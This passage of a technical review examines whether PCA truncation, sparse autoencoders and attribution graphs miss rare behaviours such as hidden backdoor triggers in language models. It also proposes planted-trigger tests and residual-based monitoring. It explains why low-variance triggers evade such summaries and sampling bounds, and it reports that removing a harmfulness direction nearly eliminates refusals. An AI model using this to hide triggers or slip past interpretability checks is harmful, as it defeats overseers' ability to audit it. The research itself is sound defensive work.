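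Friedman and colleagues also trained larger transformers, with four layers of four attention heads each, to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Predictions stayed the same consistently less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java.

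The largest gaps involved names that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head to 16 of 64 dimensions reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unseen language. This head behaves like an "induction head", which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. The gaps were smaller for spaces and keywords, which the network can often predict from nearby characters. An average over all characters therefore understates the damage to copying.

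Agreement was about as high on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training as on familiar ones, so not every change of data caused a gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

These are direct tests of summaries on new data, although the networks are small. A summary of a whole network would also simplify many heads at once, which could make the errors larger. Because the code experiment used only characters that the original network got right, it doesn't show whether the simplified networks reproduce the original's mistakes.

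Fitting the projection to more varied data might close some of these gaps, but it would not help with a feature that has little variance even in that data.

### How a network can use a feature that has little variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 binary inputs, with a separate output for each. The easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard feature is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The trained networks computed both perfectly on new lists.

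The easy feature nevertheless explains over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explains around 5%, according to a follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of one network's activations, the easy output remained perfect but the hard one fell to chance, and it stayed there until they kept at least four components.

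Two directions would have been enough if the researchers had chosen them by their effect on the outputs, as Hamadouche and Hussain's Test B does in the last hidden layer. The loss comes from ranking directions by variance, as it does in the two-state linear system.

The hard feature's direction also affects the output directly. The 2024 study found this direction by taking the difference between the activations that a regression predicts with and without the feature. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference flipped the network's answer about the hard feature on every test input and left its answers about the easy one unchanged, except when the added vector was extremely large. Flipping the hard answer took a smaller change than flipping the easy one. This fits the variances, because if two features are each present in half the inputs and one explains a tenth as much variance as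 the other, its difference vector is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about a third, as long.

Rarity reduces variance too. In another experiment, some features were present in only 10% of the training data. The networks learned them perfectly, but these features explained less variance than equally difficult ones that were present in half the data. Part of such a drop is simple arithmetic. Suppose a feature shifts the activation by a vector $d$ whenever it is present, which happens with probability $p$, independently of everything else. It then contributes

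$$p(1-p)\,\|d\|^2$$

to the total variance. For a given shift, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a feature present in half the inputs, 0.09 for one present in 10%, and about 0.000001 for a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs. The trigger would have to shift the activation 500 times as far as the common feature to contribute as much variance. PCA can therefore drop the trigger's direction even if the calibration data contain the trigger at its natural rate. If an analyst instead puts the trigger in half of the calibration data, its variance rises 250,000-fold without any change to the network.

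Easier features do not always explain more variance. Teaching a network the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance between the two features but did not close it. In ResNet image classifiers, an object's shape explained more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. With some combinations of training settings, the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

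The 2025 paper considers whether better experiments could find what PCA misses. Intervening on a direction, as in the flipping experiment, can confirm that the direction matters. But researchers usually choose which directions to test by PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test the ones these methods miss. A strong intervention on one direction can also mask the effects of others and make it look like the only cause. Ignoring variance doesn't solve the problem either, because most directions do not affect the output, including all but two in the last hidden layer of the two-output network.

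Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a complete description of the system's behaviour and checking which parts the known directions fail to explain. In a network with two outputs, this check would immediately show that the top principal components do not account for the hard feature, but nobody has a complete list of a language model's behaviours.

### Low-variance directions in language models

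*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) appears to extend this result to language models. It examines directions for 27 word-level concepts, such as verb forms, in 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and reports that they systematically avoid high-variance directions. However, the variance it measures is not the variance that PCA uses.

A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by the unembedding matrix, which has one row $\gamma(w)$ for each token $w$. The score of a token is the product of its row with the activation. Acharya and colleagues rank directions by the eigenvalues of

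$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w \gamma(w)\,\gamma(w)^\top ,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, and they add a small constant to the diagonal. For an activation $h$, leaving that constant aside, $h^\top\Sigma h$ is the average squared token score. $\Sigma$ therefore measures how strongly each direction affects the output scores, much as an observability Gramian does. It does not measure how much inputs excite the direction. A concept direction with a small eigenvalue has a weak direct effect on the scores for its length, but its variance across inputs could be large or small. So the experiment doesn't test whether PCA on activations would discard these concepts.

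The effect is also smaller than the main score makes it look. This score is 0 if a concept direction is spread over the eigenvectors in proportion to their variance, and negative if it lies more towards the low-variance end. All 17 models had negative scores, with an average of −0.28. But random directions score negatively too, because they spread evenly over the eigenvectors while the variance does not. In the models checked, the top tenth of the eigenvectors holds well over a quarter of the variance, but on average only a tenth of a random direction. Random directions in these models scored between −0.16 and −0.28.

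Acharya and colleagues compared concept directions with random directions of the same length. The concept directions were closer to the low-variance end in 13 of the 17 models. The average difference was 0.08. The exceptions were the two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

The results for all 17 models use one method of finding concept directions, which averages the difference between the activations of paired words. The researchers checked it with sparse autoencoder features in three models and with linear classifiers, or probes, in two. These checks gave scores between −0.17 and −0.28, within the range for random directions, so they add little to the evidence. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the probes scored −0.185 and random directions −0.175. In a further model, Gemma-2-9B, the probes failed, with accuracy exactly at chance for 21 of 26 concepts.

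Several predictions also failed or held only in some models:

- The project began with the idea that rescaling activations by $\Sigma$ would help to carry concept directions from one language to another. Rescaling beat a simpler method in 50.3% of comparisons. Replacing the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ with random ones gave 51.0%.
- Acharya and colleagues suggest that the high-variance end mainly carries grammar. Probes for parts of speech supported this in six of eight models on English text. The two Qwen 2.5 models showed the opposite, as did both models tested on Chinese.
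- Adding the high-variance part of a concept direction to the activations harmed text prediction more than adding the low-variance part in four of five models. This may be because directions with large eigenvalues have a stronger effect on the token scores.

The study covers only concepts that single words express, so it leaves open where a model represents honesty or an intention to deceive.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, test truncation more directly, though they truncate weight matrices instead of activations. They start from a result in random matrix theory that the singular values of a large matrix with random entries fall within a known range. For a matrix with four times as many rows as columns, the range runs from 0.5 to 1.5 on a suitable scale, so even the smallest values are a third as large as the largest. Training can push some singular values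 below this range, so an unusually small one may reflect something the network has learned.

One experiment on a Pythia model removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from all matrices of one type. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. In the two matrices of each MLP, however, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing some of the middle tenths. An analyst who discards the smallest singular values first would therefore delete these before less important ones.

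Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through small singular values, and they warn that pruning a model after safety training could remove its alignment, though they did not test this on a safety-trained model. The comparison is also uneven, because training could repair the damage only when the values were removed beforehand.

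### When a few directions are enough

Some behaviour does depend heavily on a few directions. Language models often refuse harmful requests in English but answer the same requests in languages such as Amharic or Yoruba. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied this in three models and 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text and 43.9% in those with little.

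For each of ten well-resourced languages, they computed the direction from the average activation on harmless requests to the average on harmful ones. They took the top $r$ singular directions of these ten directions and trained a classifier on them to recognise harmful requests. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, averaged over six low-resource languages and several amounts of calibration data.

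| Directions kept | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.866 | 0.781 | 0.680 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 0.879 | 0.807 | 0.713 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 0.896 | 0.802 | 0.722 | 0.807 |
| 10 | 0.895 | 0.815 | 0.720 | 0.810 |

A single direction does almost as well as ten. This method can't provide more than ten, because ten vectors span at most ten dimensions, so the results don't show whether other directions would help. They might help for Llama, which scored lower.

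The directions carried over to new languages better than the classifier's threshold did. Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower along the main direction, so a threshold set on well-resourced languages often missed them. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language often improved the result. A summary fitted on English might therefore have the right directions but still make wrong predictions in other languages.

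This is evidence for low-rank summaries in general, but not for those that keep the directions with the most variance. Aziz and colleagues found their directions by comparing requests already labelled as harmful or harmless, and an analyst has to suspect a behaviour before collecting labels for it.

A classifier can also recognise harmful requests without predicting whether the model will refuse them. Qwen2.5-7B refused only 4.4% of the harmful requests in Amharic, while the calibrated classifier labelled 83.6% of them harmful. The claim that the model refuses whatever this classifier labels harmful would therefore be wrong for at least 79% of these requests. Even when the researchers strengthened the harmfulness direction in the activations of the requests labelled harmful, 52.1% of all the harmful requests in Amharic were labelled harmful but still not refused.

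Removing the main harmfulness direction cut refusals of harmful requests in well-resourced languages to nearly zero in Qwen2.5-7B and to below 15% in the other two models. Refusal therefore depends causally on this direction, but the Amharic results show that the direction alone does not determine it.

*Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) also provides evidence that a few directions are enough for a task. For each weight matrix, Sun and Troitskii subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned weights, kept only the largest singular values of the difference, and added the result back to the original. They tested this on three models and four classification tasks.

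Fine-tuned models often learn shortcuts, which are patterns that accompany the right answer in the training data but aren't the reason for it. In one of the datasets, for example, toxic comments often mention particular identity groups, so a model can learn to treat any mention of those groups as a sign of toxicity. Sun and Troitskii measured the gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut helps and examples where it misleads. Keeping 5% to 20% of the singular values reduced this gap by 23% to 68% across all 12 combinations of model and task, and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. In their abstract, they report a fivefold reduction on one task, but the largest reduction in their main results is 68%, or about threefold.

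This result is useful for someone who wants to repair the model. But the truncated version would be misleading as an explanation of the fine-tuned model, because the fine-tuned model relies on the shortcut much more. Comparing overall accuracy would hardly reveal this difference, since truncation lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

Truncation may reduce the gap because the shortcut sits mainly in the small singular values, or because truncation returns the model partway to its state before fine-tuning, when it had not yet learned the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they cannot separate these two explanations.

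### Whether low-rank summaries miss rare, dangerous behaviour

None of these studies tests whether a low-rank summary retains a rare behaviour planted in a network. The closest is another experiment by Sun and Troitskii, who added a marker to the start of every negative film review in a training set. The fine-tuned model followed the marker and was right on only about 51% of a balanced test set. Truncation weakened its reliance on the marker only by shrinking the whole change from fine-tuning, and accuracy rose towards the original model's 87%.

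The marker appeared in every negative review, and according to Sun and Troitskii it was the only thing the model had to learn during fine-tuning. A hidden trigger would instead occur in very few inputs, and the model would learn it alongside a great deal of ordinary behaviour.

The claim that low-rank summaries miss such triggers is therefore an inference. Rare features tend to have little variance, PCA drops directions with little variance, and dropping them can change the output. Each step has some support, but no experiment here tests them together. The inference could also fail in a network where the trigger works by suppressing a direction that ordinary behaviour already uses, such as the one for harmfulness. A summary would then keep that direction, and might reproduce the triggered behaviour if it also kept whatever detects the trigger.

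### A test procedure

These studies suggest the following procedure for testing a low-rank summary:

1. **Fix the summary before testing it.** Choose the calibration data, the rank and the directions, and do not adjust them afterwards. Simplify every head or layer that the explanation covers at the same time, because tests of one head at a time can miss errors that build up.
2. **Build a separate test set for each behaviour and each change of data.** The changes might include new languages, longer inputs and more complicated structures. Each set should include inputs that the original network gets wrong, since an explanation should reproduce its mistakes too.
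3. **Compare outputs input by input.** Record the difference between the two models, instead of comparing their accuracies. Report every test set and type of prediction separately, so that frequent, easy predictions do not hide a failure on rarer ones.
4. **Vary the rank and the method of choosing directions.** At each rank, compare the high-variance directions with an equal number of random ones and an equal number chosen by their effect on the output. If the directions chosen by effect do much better, the original summary ranked directions badly.
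5. **Test the discarded part.** Take two inputs, keep the first input's values along the retained directions, and replace everything else with the values from the second. If the output changes, the discarded part matters, and this test works even if nobody knows which feature it contains. An unchanged output is weaker evidence, because both inputs may lack the feature.
6. **Plant a rare behaviour.** Train a copy of the network to respond to a trigger while it also learns an ordinary task. Fit the summary three times, with the trigger absent from the calibration data, present at its natural rate, and present in half the inputs. Then measure agreement on triggered inputs separately each time.

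The planted trigger tests the method for making summaries, because the analyst knows what the summary should contain. If the summary keeps the trigger only when half the calibration data contain it, an analyst would need to know about a trigger in advance for the summary to keep it. High agreement on ordinary inputs would then be no evidence that the summary had kept an unknown trigger. Keeping the trigger in all three cases would be encouraging, but a real trigger could use directions with even less variance. The test is therefore worth repeating with triggers of different kinds and strengths, including some that the network responds to only weakly.

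## Checking what sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Unlike PCA, which keeps a few directions and drops the rest, a sparse autoencoder can cover every direction, because its dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has entries. It still truncates because the number of features is fixed, and whatever is too rare to get its own feature ends up in the reconstruction error, or *residual*.

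### Why a rare feature gets no entry

Training minimises an average over many tokens,

$$\mathbb E\big[\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,S(z)\big],$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of the activation $h$, $z$ is the list of coefficients, and $S$ is a penalty on using too many of them.

Suppose the dictionary has room for one more entry. Using it for a feature that adds a vector of length 10 to one token in a million would reduce the squared error by 100 on that token, or by 0.0001 on average across all tokens. Using it to describe punctuation marks more precisely would reduce the average error by 0.0004 if they make up 1% of tokens and the error on each falls by only 0.04. Training to minimise average error would therefore favour the punctuation entry.

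Real dictionaries behave similarly. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a punctuation feature can split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks as the dictionary grows. Many of the added features are narrower versions of existing ones.

Sparse autoencoders also learn rare features slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that, for a feature that acts alone, the average training update is proportional to how often the feature is active. It proposes an update that divides out this factor, and reports that the autoencoder then learns rare features better. No such correction can help with a feature that never occurs in the training data. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens has a 33% chance of appearing in a sample of 400 million.

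### Two scores that barely register the loss

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by two scores. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define them as follows:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h-\hat h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}, \qquad \text{loss recovered} = 1-\frac{L_{\text{SAE}}-L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{orig}}} .$$

$\mathrm{Var}$ is the sum of the variances of all the entries. $L$ is the model's average cross-entropy in nats (units of the natural logarithm) when it runs with the original activation ($L_{\text{orig}}$), the reconstruction ($L_{\text{SAE}}$) or zeros ($L_{\text{zero}}$).

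Suppose a feature is active on only one token in a million but is very strong, adding a vector whose squared length equals the total variance of the activations. If the autoencoder omits this feature, the fraction of variance explained falls by about one millionth, for example from 80% to 79.9999%.

Loss recovered is no more sensitive. Suppose the omission raises the loss on the affected token by 10 nats, so the probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of 22,000. The average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats. In a small chat model discussed below, replacing the activation with zeros raises the average loss by about 10.2 nats, so the loss recovered also falls by about one millionth. The scores for that model come from 20 texts of 2,048 tokens each, and a sample of this size has a 4% chance of containing the feature.

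The second score also overstates how well an autoencoder performs, because its baseline replaces activations with zeros, which are a very poor substitute. In the same model, an autoencoder that recovered 95% of the loss still added 0.5 nats to it, which raises perplexity by 65%.

### What the residual contains

If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular features and the dictionary lacks some of them, the residual is the sum of the missing ones. A linear map should then be able to predict it from the activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on public autoencoders for three models, using about 247,000 activations. They fitted the matrix $b$ that minimises

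$$\big\|\,b\,h-(h-\hat h)\,\big\|^2 .$$

The fit explained 15% to 72% of the residual's variance on held-out activations, depending on the autoencoder. A similar fit explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the residual's squared length.

Widening the dictionary reduced the linearly predictable part, as one would expect if that part consists of features the autoencoder has not yet learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary widened, with the number of active features held fixed. Engels and colleagues suspect that the unpredictable part contains few unlearned features. When they trained new autoencoders on each part separately, 59% of the variance in the unpredictable part remained unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and the features learned from the unpredictable part were harder to interpret. A better method of choosing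 coefficients for the existing dictionary reduced the total error slightly but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

Both the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part isn't harmless noise. Larger autoencoders performed poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so the errors are concentrated in particular contexts.

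O'Neill and colleagues tried to reduce the residual by training autoencoders on a narrower subject, using 195,000 medical questions and answers. They compared these with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's general-purpose autoencoders for the same models. The medical autoencoders explained about 15–20% more variance. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, while the general-purpose features that responded to medical text included ones for the words "often" and "get".

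The improvement came from the linearly predictable part of the residual, which shrank. The unpredictable part, which O'Neill and colleagues measure as a share of the activation's variance, was larger than for Gemma Scope. This result weakens their conclusion that a medical autoencoder of reasonable size can learn every feature the subject requires. They also did not test rare medical features separately.

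### Tests on refusal and harmful intent

In the previous section, a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests had a causal effect on refusal. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, checked whether autoencoders capture a direction of this kind in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small, older model. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens. One used web text and the other used conversations with chatbots. On conversations, they scored as follows:

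| | Trained on conversations | Trained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active features | 57 | 75 |
| Variance explained | 81.16% | 75.42% |
| Loss recovered | 96.18% | 95.07% |
| Added loss | 0.390 nats | 0.502 nats |

The two autoencoders differ by only about one percentage point in loss recovered. Yet it took more than 32 features from the web-text autoencoder to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from the other autoencoder did. That single feature responded at the end of harmful requests. Removing its direction from the model's activations suppressed refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction did. The closest feature in the web-text dictionary responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they occurred. Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text often mentions harm but seldom contains instructions to cause it.

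The comparison used only one autoencoder per dataset, so part of the difference could be chance. But the training data mattered more than which version of the model produced the activations. An autoencoder trained on conversations reconstructed the direction better even when the activations came from the version without chat training.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran a harder test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared how well autoencoder features and a linear probe on the original activations could recognise prompts with harmful intent, including prompts wrapped in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get past a model's refusals. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen.

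The probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar data, with an AUROC (the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one) of 0.999. Single autoencoder features did much worse and could not fit the training set. Classifiers that used about 20 features fit the training set and worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

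Some of the information was missing from the reconstruction altogether. Smith and colleagues found that a probe trained on the reconstruction scored only 0.0018 lower on familiar data than one trained on the original activation, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. With the autoencoder trained further on conversations, the drops were 0.0024 and 0.039. Testing only on familiar data would have made it seem that the autoencoder had kept nearly everything.

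This doesn't prove that the dictionary was missing a specific harmful-intent feature. Smith and colleagues point out that harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts that no small set of features can express, even in a perfect dictionary. Either way, an analyst searching the dictionary won't find a feature that cleanly represents harmful intent, even though the activations contain that information.

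The autoencoders also revealed a problem with the training data. One of the best features for separating the two training sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final comparison, which helped the probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simpler methods could also reveal such problems. In that paper, autoencoders sometimes beat the baselines on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other classifiers brought no consistent improvement. The researchers' follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks like these.

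### Whether wider or targeted dictionaries are the answer

Defenders of autoencoders can reply that these dictionaries were too small or used the wrong data. Wider dictionaries do contain rarer concepts, which is good evidence that size helps, but progress is slow. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The model could list every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million features had entries for only about 60% of them.

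Anthropic's researchers also observed that an autoencoder may need about a billion features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. For a residual stream with 4,096 entries, its encoder and decoder would contain about 8 trillion numbers, a thousand times as many as an 8-billion-parameter model that it might explain.

Targeting a single subject takes less compute. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a small sample of text on a subject, retrieved similar passages from a large corpus, and trained an existing autoencoder further on them. For physics, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text. They then measured what proportion of the rare tokens in physics papers were among the ten tokens that at least one feature most strongly promoted. This proportion was significantly higher for the targeted autoencoder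 than for one trained further on general web text.

They also tried a "tilted" loss that gives more weight to the worst-reconstructed examples:

$$\tilde L_t = \frac1t\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{tL_i}\Big) .$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. If 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10, the average is 1.009, but $\tilde L_1$ is 3.2 and $\tilde L_{10}$ is 9.3. A rare feature therefore counts for much more, provided it occurs in the batch. Muhamed and colleagues found that the tilted loss improved the detection of concepts but made control over them somewhat less precise. It shifts the objective from average error towards worst-case error, but only over the training sample.

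In another test, they used targeted autoencoders to remove gender information from a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on data containing only male professors and female nurses. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 12.5%. Five biographies were enough to guide the retrieval, but they already knew that gender was the shortcut and used balanced data to choose which features to remove.

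Training on targeted data doesn't always help, either. Smith and colleagues added the harmful and harmless prompts from their classification task to the autoencoder's training data, and it made no significant difference to the result.

The data therefore support using targeted dictionaries for a known subject. If the trigger is unknown, an analyst has no sample to start the retrieval with, and a general dictionary may need to be impractically wide.

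### Error nodes in attribution graphs

The residual becomes a bigger problem when an explanation covers many layers. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) reports that inserting reconstructions at five layers of Llama 3.1 8B at once raised the loss to almost 10 nats, which is worse than predicting each word from its overall frequency.

They then trained small additions to the model's weights so that its outputs when using the reconstructions were closer to its original outputs. With seven autoencoders, this cut the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. With one, it removed 30% to 55% of the loss the autoencoder had added. Most of the improvement came on tokens where the loss was already low, so the training may do little for the rare cases that matter here.

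Anthropic's attribution graphs instead keep the residual in the explanation. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts MLP outputs instead of reconstructing an activation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The resulting *replacement model* keeps the original attention layers.

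When the transcoder's predictions replaced all the MLP outputs, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts from a large text collection. Barez and colleagues still give this figure in their 2026 survey. They say the method has had few later applications, partly because training is expensive, and that existing tests on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs are inadequate. Agreement on the most likely token is also a coarse measure.

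To explain a single prompt $x_0$, the researchers correct the replacement model. They record the original's attention patterns and rescaling factors on that prompt and hold them fixed. At each layer $\ell$, they also add the transcoder's error,

$$e_\ell(x_0) = m_\ell(x_0)-\hat m_\ell(x_0) ,$$

where $m_\ell$ is the MLP's true output and $\hat m_\ell$ the prediction. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations exactly.

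The attribution graph shows how this corrected model arrives at its output. The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the errors. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making such graphs, calculates the direct effect of each feature, input token and error node on every other feature and on the output. If much of the effect on the output comes from error nodes, the graph shows that the features explain little of it, which a circuit diagram with only features would hide.

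The exact match doesn't measure the quality of the explanation. A transcoder with no features would predict zero everywhere, but the corrected model would still match exactly because the error nodes would contain the complete MLP outputs.

Small error nodes on one prompt also don't limit the error on another. Suppose the transcoder lacks a feature that detects a trigger phrase. If the original prompt doesn't contain the phrase, the feature would have been inactive, so its absence adds nothing to $e_\ell(x_0)$ and the graph can look complete. The error changes on a prompt that contains the phrase, and the analyst can calculate it only by running the original MLPs on that prompt. If the analyst reuses the old errors or omits them, the exact match no longer applies.

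Error nodes could still help with monitoring. If the original model runs on every prompt anyway, a monitor can compute the error and flag prompts where it is unusually large. For autoencoders, Engels and colleagues' fit provides a baseline by predicting the residual's length from the activation. A residual much longer than predicted would show that something is unexplained, but not what it is. This check could miss a trigger that changes the activation only slightly.

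### Before concluding that a behaviour is absent

Suppose an analyst searches a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for a feature related to deception and finds none. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes the probability that a feature is relevant when it activates, which researchers often check, from the probability that the autoencoder finds a feature, given that the feature is important. Only the second helps the analyst judge how strongly the failed search suggests that the model has no important deception feature.

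If the analyst can produce inputs that elicit the behaviour, or something close to it, several checks are possible:

1. Find out how often similar inputs occur in the autoencoder's training data. If they are nearly absent, train it further on data that include them and search again.
2. Train one linear probe on the original activations and another on the reconstructions, then test both on unfamiliar kinds of input. If only the first works, the autoencoder has lost the information. If both work, the information may be spread over many features. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, so this check can reveal a gap in the dictionary but not a cause of the behaviour.
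3. Look for *feature absorption*. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that stays silent on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over its role. A search based on when features activate could miss a concept for the same reason. Inputs where the probe responds strongly but the expected feature doesn't are the ones to examine.
4. Replace the activations with their reconstructions on these inputs and see whether the behaviour survives. If it disappears, repeat the test with a change of the same length in the direction of the difference between two random activations. If the behaviour survives that, the residual probably contains something it needs.
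5. Repeat the search with other dictionary sizes and random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them, although they differed only in their starting weights. Barez and colleagues add that rare features vary the most.

Without such inputs, the analyst can still estimate how often the search succeeds by adapting the planted-trigger test for low-rank summaries. The analyst plants several behaviours of similar rarity, trains autoencoders without using knowledge of them, and counts how many the search finds.

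Suppose it finds 60% of them, and the analyst initially thought there was a 10% chance that the real model had the behaviour. If the search never reports a behaviour that isn't there, finding nothing lowers that chance to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.4}{0.1\times0.4+0.9} \approx 4.3\% .$$

If the search finds only 5% of the planted behaviours, the chance falls only to 9.5%.

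## Estimating how often the model and its explanation disagree

Planted behaviours show how well a search works. An analyst can also measure failures without a search, by running the original and simplified models on the same random inputs and counting how often they disagree.

### What a clean sample rules out

Choose a measure and a tolerance, so that each input either counts as a disagreement or does not. If the true rate of disagreement is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent inputs show none is

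$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn} .$$

If the disagreement rate $p$ is above $\ln(20)/n$, the chance of finding no disagreements in $n$ randomly sampled inputs is below 1 in 20. Since $\ln 20$ is about 3, finding none gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. For 99.9% confidence, the limit is $6.9/n$. If the sample contains one disagreement, the 95% limit is $4.7/n$.

This limit needs no assumptions about the network or the explanation. It is also much tighter than the earlier general formula for scores between 0 and 1. If 18,400 tests find no disagreements, the disagreement rate is limited to 0.00016, whereas the general formula leaves a margin of 0.01 for the same number of tests.

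Even so, the limit is weak for rare behaviour. After three million inputs with no disagreement, it is still one in a million, or 1,000 disagreements per billion queries. Lowering it to one per billion would take three billion such inputs, with both models run on each.

The inputs have to be independent, so a thousand paraphrases of one prompt provide much less information than a thousand unrelated prompts. The analyst also has to finalize the explanation before drawing the sample.

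The limit holds only for the distribution the sample was drawn from. If no input is more than $K$ times as likely in use as in that distribution, the rate of disagreement in use is at most $K$ times as high. In the trigger example, an attacker raised the frequency of a phrase from one in a million to one in two, so $K$ is 500,000. A sample of three million inputs with no disagreements then limits the rate in use only to 50%.

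### Limiting the effect of missed components

Random tests can also bound how much a circuit leaves out. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studies how to find the components that matter for a behaviour without patching each one separately. For the language model Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, patching every neuron activation separately would take 2.7 billion runs.

*Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. The estimate can be far too small if the slope is unrepresentative, for example when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. It can also be too small when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Kramár and colleagues corrected for both problems but could not guarantee that the method had missed nothing.

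They therefore patched random subsets of the components outside the top 1,024. For each component, they compared the average effect of subsets that included it with that of subsets that did not. If a component has a large effect, the two averages should differ widely. A statistical test then gives a threshold $\theta$ such that, with a confidence of 90%, 99% or 99.9%, no remaining component has an effect above $\theta$.

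The test assumes that the effects of patched components roughly add up and that the measurements are close to normally distributed. It also bounds each component's effect separately, so if a million components each have an effect just below $\theta$, omitting all of them could change the output by nearly a million times $\theta$. When the test covers many prompts, it bounds only the average effect, so a component that acts only on a rare trigger would pass.

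### Sampling from a different distribution

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the general task *low probability estimation*. The task is to estimate how likely a model's output is to have some property, under a given input distribution, when that probability is too small for direct sampling. With $n$ samples and a probability far below $1/n$, the observed frequency is almost always zero, so sampling cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

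*Importance sampling* draws inputs from another distribution $q$, under which the rare event $A$ is common, and corrects for the change. If $p$ is the original distribution, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[x\in A] = \sum_{x\in A} p(x) = \sum_{x\in A} q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[x\in A]\right].$$

Each sampled input in $A$ therefore counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1. Suppose an explanation fails exactly when a trigger phrase occurs, which happens once in a million inputs, and $q$ puts the phrase in half of them. Each triggered input has weight $0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002$. About 500 of 1,000 samples contain the phrase, so the estimate is $500\times0.000002/1{,}000$, or one in a million. Its typical relative error is 3%, and direct sampling would need about a billion inputs to match that precision.

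The hard part is choosing $q$. Suppose there is a second, equally rare trigger that $q$ does not favour. The formula is still correct on average over many repetitions, but nearly every set of 1,000 samples will miss the second trigger, with no sign that anything is missing, and give an estimate that is half the true rate.

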